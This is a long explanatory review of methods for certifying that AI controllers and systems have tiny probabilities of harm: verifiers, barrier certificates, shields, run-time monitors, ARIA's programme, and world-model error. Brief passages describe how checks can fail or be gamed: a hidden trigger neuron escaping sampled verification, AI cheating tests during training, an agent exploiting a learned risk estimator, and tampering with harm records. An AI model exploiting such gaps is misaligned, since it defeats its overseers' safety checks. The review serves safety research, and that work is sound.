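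The number of inputs still limits the method. In a test on US census data, networks of ten neurons predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the verifier checked whether the predictions treated men and women similarly. It finished within 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight, which have 2.4 billion combinations of values. This fairness test compares two ordinary rates, so it needs far less precision than a one-in-a-million claim.

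The number of neurons had much less effect on the running time, which hardly changed as a network with four inputs grew to 10,000 neurons. However, the larger networks predicted income no better than the small ones, so they may not have learned a more complicated decision boundary. Verification could be harder for a task that needs a large network.

### Network bounds with 99 percent confidence

Many verifiers check whether any small change to an image can alter a network's classification. If they prove that none can, the failure probability bound for that neighbourhood of images is 0. They then have no failure boundary to trace, so they can handle images with hundreds or thousands of pixel values. But each proof covers only a small region around one image, and a probability bound for a whole deployment would also have to cover everything outside those regions.

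These verifiers first calculate a range for every neuron, and loose ranges can make the proof fail. For one toy network, interval arithmetic puts the output between −56 and 32, but the true range is −33 to 18.9. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate the ranges from random samples instead. Their method, PT-LiRPA, certified image changes up to 3.62 times as large as sound methods could. It also gave answers for some competition problems that the leading sound tools couldn't settle.

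These results hold with at least 99 percent confidence. Sampling can show that few inputs push a neuron beyond its estimated range. It takes about 4.6 million samples to show with 99 percent confidence that at most one input in a million pushes the neuron past one end of the range, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. But those few inputs might push it far past that end, so Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate how far the true extremes lie beyond the sampled ones.

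A neuron that activates only on a trigger found in one input in a billion would probably not activate in any of the 4.6 million samples. Its estimated range would then be too narrow, and the verifier could certify a network that fails whenever the trigger appears. A sound range would include the neuron's activation on the trigger. Even without such a trigger, a 1 percent chance that the certificate is wrong is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold. Marzari and colleagues offer the method as a complement to sound verification, for problems that sound tools can't solve.

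### Training a certificate for a controller

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. Researchers often give it a reach-avoid task, in which it must reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced a way to train a controller together with a second neural network that serves as its certificate. The second network gives each state a non-negative danger score. For a failure bound of one in a million, the score must meet three conditions:

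- It is at most 1 at every starting state.
- It is at least 1,000,000 at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever the score is below 1,000,000, its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

The barrier inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to at most one in a million. The steady fall also prevents the system from running forever without reaching either the target or an unsafe state, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least 99.9999 percent.

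The guarantee has no time limit, even if the noise never vanishes, because the third condition applies only until the system reaches the target. The certificate therefore covers only one trip. A delivery robot that makes one trip a minute makes 525,600 trips a year. If the bound were one in a million per trip, the bound for the year would be about 0.53, provided that every trip ends where the next one is allowed to start.

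Training works as a loop:

1. Train a controller with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching the target and penalises it for entering the unsafe region.
2. Train the score network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition. Adjust the controller at the same time.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If a check fails, use a finer grid or add the failing states to the training data, then repeat.

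The final check makes the certificate sound. The verifier covers the state space with a grid. At each grid point, it divides the possible noise into cells and uses the highest next score in each cell, which gives an upper bound on the expected next score. To cover the states between grid points, it requires the score to fall by more than the grid spacing multiplied by *K*, a limit on how steeply the relevant functions can change.

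If the expected score falls by 0.1 at each point and *K* is 100, the spacing must be below 0.001. That requires about a million points for a unit square and a trillion for a four-dimensional unit cube. If the loop runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, and the controller may still be safe.

### From 90 percent to 99.9999 percent

The 2022 method certified success probabilities of 90.4 to 93.3 percent on three tasks with two state variables. Even 99 percent would leave a failure bound of 1 in 100, ten thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold. The main obstacle was how steeply the score must rise. For a bound of one in a million, it must go from 1 to 1,000,000 between the starting region and the unsafe region, so *K* is huge and the grid must be extremely fine.

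In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues train the network to produce the logarithm of the score. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. The verifier must still check that the expected value of the original score falls, but it can use the smaller steepness limit for the logarithm. In one of their examples, with a failure bound of 1 in 10,000, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser along each axis, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points with two variables and about 13 million times fewer with four.

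They also calculate the steepness of neural networks more accurately. The simplest method multiplies the maximum steepness of the layers, which assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is always the direction the next layer stretches most. For a small example network, this gives a limit of 10. Tracking how much each neuron affects the output reduces the limit to 6, and using the fact that the neurons are partly linear reduces it to 4, the exact value for this network.

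The table shows the smallest failure bound that each method certified. A failure here means not reaching the target safely.

| Task | State variables | 2022 bound | 2024 bound | Time for the 2024 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.067 | 10⁻⁶ | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | not tested | 10⁻⁶ | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.079 | 10⁻⁶ | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.096 | 10⁻⁶ | 137 s |
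| Triple integrator | 3 | not tested | 10⁻⁶ | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | not tested | 10⁻⁴ | 400 s |
| Four-variable task | 4 | not tested | 10⁻⁴ | up to 90 min |

Only five of the ten attempts at the four-variable result succeeded, and the planar robot test timed out at one in a million. Better hardware doesn't explain the improvement, although the 2024 tests used a powerful graphics processor. When Badings and colleagues ran their own version of the 2022 method on the same machine, within half an hour it certified the pendulum at 80 percent but not at 90 percent.

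In these tests, a small failure probability was no longer the main difficulty. The linear system took about as long to certify at 80 percent as at 99.9999 percent. Badings and colleagues tried no stricter target, but judging by the logarithm, one might be feasible. To keep the delivery robot's total risk for a year below one in a million, each trip would need a bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹², and the true risk per trip would have to be that low too. The logarithm would then have to rise by about 27 instead of 13.8, only about twice as much.

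The paper doesn't give the true failure probabilities, so nobody can calculate from these results how many times larger the certified bounds are. The method requires bounded noise, so the true failure probability could be 0 for some of the certified controllers. The certificates meet the one-in-a-million threshold either way, but they don't show how the method would perform on a system whose true risk is only slightly below that threshold.

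The controllers were also easier to certify than an arbitrary trained network, because their training before verification penalised steepness and the learner could change the controller whenever a check failed. The team then tried starting from controllers that four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms had trained without this penalty. Most of these still led to certificates at 99.9999 percent, but no single choice of training settings worked reliably on every task.

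Certificates with such small bounds could help with longer tasks. Badings and colleagues say their techniques would also apply to the type of certificate that Žikelić and colleagues used for chains of shorter trips, although they didn't test this. If the system changes, an old certificate may no longer be valid. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes learning and checking neural certificates in a loop as the state of the art, and aims to reuse their guarantees after such a change.

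### Interval models and verification competitions

The main alternative to a neural certificate is interval abstraction, which turns the controlled system into a finite model with a range for each transition probability. When the controller is a neural network, the verifier must first bound the actions the network might output in each cell of states.

This approach can bound the risk over a fixed number of steps without finding a certificate function, but the probability ranges must be very narrow. If the upper limit on the probability of failing directly from a safe cell is 10⁻⁸ per step, the risk bound for a 100-step task can reach the one-in-a-million threshold. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of grid points for a neural certificate.

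Competitions might eventually allow fair comparisons between these approaches. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous systems and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) cover its category for stochastic models. They mainly aimed to introduce new benchmarks, so the report is more useful for defining shared problems than for tracking how small certified probabilities have become.

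*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes another category in the 2026 competition, for neural networks that control physical systems. The task in this category has traditionally been to check whether any permitted behaviour is unsafe, without assigning probabilities. Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) report on systems that change at constant rates between switches, and they list stochastic barrier functions among their topics. They don't rank the tools because the problems are too varied.

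### Learned world models

In the controller tests, people supplied the equations for how the system moves. An AI system in a complicated environment might instead have to learn its world model from data. A verifier can treat a learned model as one more neural network. In 2022 Rayan Mazouz, Luca Laurenti, Morteza Lahijanian and others adapted barrier certificates to systems whose next state is a neural network's prediction plus random noise. Their method handled networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer.

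The grid check can take much more computation with learned dynamics, because *K* is proportional to the steepness of the world model. If the verifier can prove only that a learned model is at most 100 times as steep as the hand-written equations, it may need 100 times as many grid points along each axis, or a million times as many in total with three state variables. Training the world model to be smooth would help, but it could make the model less accurate where the real system changes abruptly.

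The problem is even larger for models that predict camera images. Latent world models compress each image into a shorter list of numbers and predict how that list changes. Dreamer, a well-known family of these models, uses hundreds to thousands of numbers. Dividing each axis into only ten slices would give a 500-number state 10⁵⁰⁰ cells. The specification would also have to identify which lists represent harm, although the individual numbers often have no obvious meaning.

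Bayesian neural networks represent uncertainty about their own weights by treating them as random, so the verifier has to consider a distribution over all the weights as well as the inputs. Boetius and colleagues leave these networks out because they usually have far more weights than inputs. A network with five inputs and 34,000 random weights would be a 34,005-dimensional problem. All these bounds apply to the learned model, so the real risk can exceed the certified bound if that model is wrong.

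### The distance to a general AI system

The certified controllers and their certificates each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, or roughly 34,000 weights, while large language models have many billions. The number of possible inputs is a greater obstacle than model size. No grid could cover the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token prompts for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the model's later inputs also depend on what it writes and how people respond.

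The horizon is also different. A certified trip ends at a predefined target, such as a small region around a pendulum's upright position. A general AI system would take on new tasks for as long as people used it, and its certificate would have to cover the changes between tasks. The earlier example of a deployment with 100 million decisions required an average bound of 10⁻¹⁴ per decision, whereas the smallest bound in the controller tests is 10⁻⁶ for a whole trip.

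Between 2022 and 2024, the best bound for each of the three shared tasks shrank by a factor of 67,000 to 96,000. The number of state variables changed much less. All three 2022 tasks had two, and the 2024 method reached one in a million only on tasks with two or three. Much of the improvement in the bounds came from one mathematical change, the use of logarithms, so it doesn't establish a rate that anyone could extrapolate. It does show that bounds can improve suddenly when someone finds a better form of certificate.

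*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects these danger scores with value functions, the predictions of future reward that reinforcement learning already uses. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking certificates while a system runs. Either could make certificates easier to obtain or use, but neither by itself removes the need to prove something about every relevant state.

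More computing power would help only slightly as long as verifiers rely on grids. If each axis needs 100 points, a computer 100 times as powerful can handle only one more variable in the same time. The ring of a thousand units described earlier avoided this limit because every unit followed the same simple rule and had only a small effect on its neighbour. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this structure, so designers would probably have to build it in.

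## Designing systems to be certifiable and using AI to find proofs

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want developers to choose tasks and designs for which a tight proof exists, then have AI search for that proof. They don't expect to be able to verify arbitrary systems. Some of these designs keep the neural network out of the proof.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

Dalrymple suggests training controllers on the states where a verifier's check fails, much as Badings and colleagues did. This can lower the true probability of harm. Badings and colleagues also penalised steepness, which makes the proof easier.

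A drawback of smooth controllers is that they can't react sharply. Suppose a robot must stop before it reaches a wall. If its speed command can fall by 10 percent of full speed per centimetre, it starts slowing 10 centimetres away. If the command can fall by only 1 percent per centimetre, the robot starts slowing a metre away, and every trip takes longer.

Training an image classifier to be certifiable can greatly reduce its accuracy. Ordinary networks correctly classify about 95 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Researchers have trained other networks so that they can prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 3 percent won't alter the answer, but these networks get only about half the images right.

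### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent chooses and replaces any that are too risky. The same shield works with any agent, so the verifier needs to analyse the world model and the shield but not the agent's neural network.

Shields can also speed up learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested a shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, and the agents needed orders of magnitude fewer practice episodes. But this kind of shield doesn't guarantee safety, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. It judges each action separately, so small increases in risk can build up. If a shield allows any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk, an agent that starts with a risk of 10⁻⁷ can reach about 10 percent after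 20 allowed actions.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of this general kind can always enforce a probability limit while leaving every safe agent alone. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of being sent to a left or a right room, and each room has a shortcut with an accident risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one room has a total risk of 10⁻⁶, which is within a one-in-a-million limit, but a robot that would take it in both has twice that risk. When a robot is in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. To guarantee the limit, the shield must therefore block one shortcut for every robot, including those that would never have used the other.

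Their solution is a shield that starts strict and allows more actions as it processes records of the agent's behaviour. In their tests, these shields were significantly more permissive than the alternatives and still guaranteed safety, but building them can require very large records.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead makes the agent declare in advance how it will divide a risk budget. In the example, a robot with a budget of 10⁻⁶ can assign 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the left room and nothing to the right, because the average over the two rooms is 10⁻⁶. The shield then allows only the left shortcut. The paper proves that an agent using this shield stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best policy under the shield can come close to the best safe policy overall.

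This shielding method needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. It also needs a sound upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from each state, which interval iteration can provide. If that bound is above one in a million for the starting state, the shield can't be built for that limit. If the bound is lower but still loose, the system can still pass, but it may have less room within the risk limit for useful actions that carry some risk.

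Two other methods don't require known probabilities:

- *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each probability from samples, and its shield assumes the worst values. The agents' performance recovered as the number of samples grew. By the zero-failure bound, a threshold of one in a million would require millions of samples for each action.
- *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate. An error of one in a thousand in that estimate would be a thousand times the threshold. Its theory also covers only environments without randomness.

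### Backup controllers and run-time checks

Another design pairs a high-performance controller with a simple backup. A monitor hands control to the backup whenever it can't show that the main controller's next action is safe.

Suppose a neural network can push *x* in either direction in the earlier example system, where each step halves *x* and adds standard normal noise. Before each push, the monitor calculates the average position that would result. If that position is within 4 of zero, the push goes ahead; otherwise, the backup steers *x* to an average position of zero. Whichever controller acts, *x* can reach the failure limit of 10 only if the noise moves it at least 6 further from zero, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per step. The risk over 100 steps is therefore at most about 10⁻⁷, whatever the network does.

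The monitor does, however, restrict what the network can do. To keep the risk below one in a million over 100 steps, the monitor can allow only average positions within about 4.4 of zero. Over a million steps, that limit falls to about 3.0. The network therefore couldn't hold *x* near 8, even though 8 is a safe position.

The proof also assumes that the monitor knows *x* exactly and that the backup always works. Some tasks have no safe backup, since switching off a power grid or stopping surgery halfway can itself cause harm.

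The US Air Force uses a similar design in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with normal flying. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots since 2014, but that record doesn't give an upper bound on the remaining crash risk.

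A run-time check covers only the situation the system is in. Dalrymple notes that this helps when checking every possible case in advance would take exponential time. Ten variables with a thousand values each have 10³⁰ combinations, but a machine that makes ten decisions a second makes about 3 billion in ten years. Each check must finish within a tenth of a second, or the backup must take over. The risks from each decision also add up, so keeping the total below one in a million over ten years allows an average of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per decision.

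Run-time checks still require some work in advance. Before allowing an action, the monitor must check that the backup could still take over afterwards, so someone has to prove beforehand that the backup works from every state where it might be needed. This is easier than verifying the main controller if the backup is simple, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

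### Choosing a suitable task

Dalrymple's thesis sets criteria for the programme's first applications. Scientists must broadly agree on how the phenomenon involved works and be able to measure it in enough detail. It must also be predictable in principle, and not too sensitive to initial conditions. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of components. Each application should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today, and have an existing method to compare against. His examples include balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

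Predictability matters because a verifier has to cover every state the system might be in. If small differences double at each step, a verifier given the starting state to within one part in a million cannot narrow down the system's state at all after 20 steps. In the example system without a network, differences halve at each step, so uncertainty about the starting state soon becomes negligible.

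These criteria rule out much of what a general AI system might do. No agreed theory predicts how people will respond to a persuasive argument or how a market will react to a new trading strategy. Dalrymple also wanted the programme's safety specifications to focus on harm that might arise within the system itself. But he doesn't seem to have applied the criteria strictly, because his list of possible applications includes weather prediction, which is sensitive to initial conditions.

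He accepts that certified systems may be much less valuable than unrestricted ones. He uses a simple game-theory model to argue that countries could rationally agree to use only certified systems for a time if these captured more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's potential value and the whole effort took less than 15 years.

### Searching for proofs with AI

Formal proofs have traditionally required a lot of expert labour. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person-year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

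AI can now do some of this work. The call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose built-in solver fills in much of the proof. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27 percent in Lean, a proof assistant where the model usually has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also found that success at a simpler Dafny task rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year, so these figures probably understate what newer models can do.

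AI systems have also produced machine-checked proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated them into the formal language Lean. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in 2025.

With a small proof checker, there is no need to trust the AI in any of these cases. Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that such a checker is also much harder to cheat during training than a set of software tests, because the AI must prove its program correct in all cases. However, the checker can't detect important omissions from the specification.

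These successes show that AI can find proofs of manageable length when they exist, as they do for all Olympiad problems. For a complicated world model, nobody knows in advance whether there is a short proof that its risk is tiny, and if NP and coNP differ, some harmless models have no such proof. Better search can't help with those models, but a designer can change the system and try again.

In the 100-step example without a network, an AI that replaced *x*² with an exponential function would turn a useless proof into a very good one. If the noise were heavy-tailed, the true risk would be too high for any certificate, so the AI would have to propose a different design, such as a wider failure limit or a barrier against large shocks.

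Machine learning has already tightened some probability bounds, including those from Badings and colleagues' trained certificates. But people designed the form of those certificates, and training only filled in the numbers. A general AI system that invented a new kind of certificate could achieve more. The programming benchmark doesn't measure that ability, because its tasks are about whether a program is correct, not how likely it is to fail.

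### How ARIA's programme has changed

Dalrymple's programme was due to test many of these ideas together. Its machine-learning strand aimed to train a controller for a complex system in simulation, prove probability bounds for it, and show that it performed better than uncertified controllers. This would have directly tested whether a useful system can have a tight bound.

ARIA cancelled the strand in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be successful.

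Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new version of his thesis in May 2026. Under the new version, the £18 million set aside for machine learning goes to tools for modelling and proof instead, and cybersecurity is the first application. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but the smaller projects already under way will continue.

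ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA is accepting further proposals in quarterly rounds. Under the call's original plan, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate team attacks it for a week, and the last week is spent reviewing the results. The plan includes attacks partly because the specification may be incomplete or leave out a real route of attack.

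Most of these proofs will probably show that some kind of attack is impossible in the model, which means the bound on its probability there is 0. They will provide evidence about how large a system AI can help verify, but less about how close a bound can get to a small positive probability.

The programme still aims for probability bounds, and its new thesis includes specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The thesis also describes certifying a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup together as one system. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, the family that includes Badings and colleagues' danger scores. Radu Calinescu at the University of York leads another active project, on modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour. The programme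 is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann hasn't decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

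## When the world model itself is wrong

A certificate bounds the probability of harm within a world model. If the model leaves out a way for harm to happen in the real world, even a flawless proof doesn't cover it. When the certified bound is one in a million, the chance of such an omission can easily be higher than the bound itself.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

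P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 10⁻⁶, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A certified bound of 10⁻⁹ would narrowly miss a threshold of one in a million, and so would a bound of 10⁻¹². If nothing limits the risk when the argument is flawed, the developer has to show that the chance of a flaw is below one in a million.

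Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is this small, a flaw is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher.

Flaws in published research are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Machine-checked proofs should reduce errors, but only in the calculations. In the tank example, a proof checker would confirm that 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁷ even though one corroded fitting would disable both the sensor and the valve.

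The checker and the computer running it can also be faulty. Ord and colleagues mention a 1993 flaw in Intel's Pentium chip that affected 3 to 5 million processors, and a bug that went unnoticed for nine years in Java's standard search routine because it appeared only with very large lists. A small checker, and a second one written separately and run on different hardware, would make such faults less likely to matter. Someone must also confirm that the certificate describes the machine actually in use, including its wiring and chips.

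A second, independent argument for safety can reduce the risk much more than a tighter bound. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two world models that rely on the same textbook or data can share a mistake.

### Errors at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for model error over time. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe in the model for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it stays safe in reality with probability at least

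(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps and a total risk of one in a million, *e* must be about 10⁻⁹. The formula counts every model error as harmful. If only one error in a thousand led to harm, *e* could be a thousand times larger, but the developer would need evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

The zero-failure bound requires about 3 billion observed steps without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that *e* is below 10⁻⁹. At one step per second, that would take one machine 95 years, or a thousand machines 35 days.

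Those observations must also match the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely. A tester might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but they warn that this could stop being true if human drivers became more aggressive around such vehicles. Even if nothing changes, a million miles without a failure supports that claim with only 63 percent confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create new situations itself, which will make past observations less relevant.

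Counting a model's errors works only if an observer can recognise an error. An observer who sees the liquid rise faster than the model's maximum rate knows the model is wrong, but no single observation can refute a probability. Suppose the model gives a pump a 0.5 chance of restarting after a power cut, and this figure has to be accurate to about 10⁻⁹. Measuring it that precisely would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ power cuts.

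### Adding model error to the bound

Some errors in a model barely affect the probability of harm, while others increase it enormously. Mathematicians have several ways to measure the distance between a model and reality, and each changes the certified bound differently.

Total variation is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under the model and its true probability. This difference must be added to the certified bound. If the total variation is 10⁻⁷, a certified bound of 10⁻¹² becomes about 10⁻⁷, and tightening the proof cannot bring it below that.

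The likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome in reality divided by its probability in the model. If this ratio is at most *R* for every outcome, the real probability of harm is at most *R* times the model's. For example, if the model's risk is 10⁻⁹ and *R* is 100, the real risk is at most 10⁻⁷. This is the most useful kind of limit for tiny probabilities, but it is hard to justify. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, call it untenable in many cases because it requires extreme values to become rare at least as fast in reality as in the model. Their example is a set of 124 measured lifetimes of lithium-ion batteries. Few of these are extreme, so there is little data to test the model on the values that determine the risk.

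A weaker condition limits only the average of the ratio over real outcomes. If that average is *R*, the second-order Rényi divergence, another measure of distance, is the logarithm of *R*. The real probability of harm is then at most

√(*R* × model probability).

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) compares this kind of bound with the stricter one in a different setting, where both bounds limit how much one person's data can affect a published result. The square root makes the bound much looser for rare events. A model value of 10⁻¹² gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ × √*R*, which can't be below one in a million because *R* is never below 1.

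The table shows what four different assumptions imply for the real probability of harm.

| What is known about the model error | Model gives 10⁻⁹ | Model gives 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation is at most 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ratio never exceeds 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| The ratio averages at most 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The logarithm of the ratio averages at most ln 2 | 0.042 | 0.030 |

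The average ratio can be 2 even when the model has a very large error. If harm has probability 10⁻¹² in the model and 10⁻⁶ in reality, the ratio is a million, but harm occurs so rarely that it adds only 1 to the average. The last row uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how well a model fits. A model can fit well by that measure and still assign a probability of one in a trillion to a harm whose real probability is 3 percent. Birrell and colleagues explain that bounding the probability of rare events requires control over all the moments of the ratio's logarithm (its mean, variance and so on), while relative entropy controls only the mean.

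Rényi divergences of higher order reduce the penalty. At order 10, the bound raises the model probability to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, but the developer must then limit a divergence that gives more weight to extreme ratios between the true and model probabilities.

These divergences are convenient over long horizons because, as *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) notes, they add up across independent parts. Suppose a model assumes normal noise, and the real noise has the same spread but a mean that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. The likelihood ratio has no maximum, but the Rényi divergence is finite. Over 100 steps, with the best choice of order, a risk of 10⁻¹² under the model means a real risk of at most about 10⁻⁹. Over 1,000 steps, the bound rises to about 10⁻⁴, and for some events the real probability is more than half of that.

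Small errors can also partly cancel. Suppose each step's likelihood ratio stays within 1 percent of 1. Multiplying the worst ratios over 1,000 steps raises the bound by a factor of 21,000. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) gives a formula that uses the fact that the errors are rarely all in the same direction. Over the same 1,000 steps, for a model risk of 10⁻¹², this formula gives a bound only about ten times higher than that risk. Over a million steps, neither method gives a useful bound.

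A feasible number of measurements can therefore rule out some model errors. About 40,000 measurements can locate the mean of the noise to within a hundredth of a standard deviation, and over 1,000 steps an error that small raises a risk of 10⁻¹² only to about 10⁻¹¹. But this calculation assumes the noise is normal, and the measurements can't confirm that in the tails, because 40,000 normal draws have only about a 2 percent chance of including one more than five standard deviations from the mean.

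### Sets of models

A verifier can use a set of models and take the highest probability of harm that any of them gives as the bound, instead of measuring the error of one model. If the set includes an accurate description of reality, the bound also holds in reality. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a sound over-approximation. A model of this kind might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, not its exact value.

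Widening the set makes it more likely to include the truth, but it also raises the bound. In the earlier system, each step halves *x* and adds standard normal noise, and harm occurs if *x* gets 10 away from zero within 100 steps. If an unknown influence also pushes *x* by up to some fixed amount at every step, the pushes together shift *x* by at most twice that amount, because each step halves the effect of earlier pushes.

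| Largest push per step | Bound on failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | more than 1 (vacuous) |

The system can still meet the one-in-a-million threshold under an unknown push larger than the typical noise. It no longer can when the push reaches 2, and at 4 the bound is useless. The set approach therefore works best for systems with a large safety margin and a strong tendency to correct themselves.

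Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model, and their top level uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That removes model error, but few specifications about the physical world would pass, because an environment that may do anything can cause almost any physical harm. The next level down consists of models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as very ambitious because of the computation involved.

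Over-approximation can also reject safe actions. Ammann suggests screening a virus by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This avoids simulating a whole body, but she acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies.

### Letting evidence choose among theories

In a set of models, every member counts as equally credible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead give each theory about the world a prior probability and update it with data to get a posterior probability. Before each action, their system looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and blocks the action if that theory's predicted risk is too high.

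The simpler version assumes that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The system multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the chosen theory never predicts a lower risk than the true theory, but their theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

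The other version allows observations to depend on each other, as they do when an agent learns from its own actions. It relies on the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The system can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is large enough relative to the combined posterior of the more probable theories, and use the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this maximum is a valid upper bound at all times.

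To keep risk below one in a million, δ must be tiny. Suppose we allot half the permitted risk to the chance that the guarantee fails, so δ is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the true theory is one of 1,024 with equal priors. The system must then keep any theory with more than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the posterior. If each observation is twice as probable under the true theory as under a false one, 31 observations are enough to push the false theory below that level. But no amount of data rules out a theory that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far and predicts disaster only for a new action. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting excess caution as an open problem.

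They also give a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted risk, then divides by δ times the true theory's prior. With the same numbers, the division makes the result about 2 billion times larger, so even after the system had identified the true theory, an action would pass only if its real risk was below about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Both versions assume that the list of theories is countable and that the true theory has a positive prior. If the true theory isn't on the list, the bounds don't apply. The system also needs accurate posteriors, which usually take too much computing power to calculate. Bengio and colleagues suggest using neural networks to estimate them, which would introduce another source of error that an agent might learn to exploit.

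A further problem is that data can't distinguish the theory that an event is harmful from the theory that somebody records it as harmful. Both predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so a cautious system has to keep both. It could then avoid a first act of tampering with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

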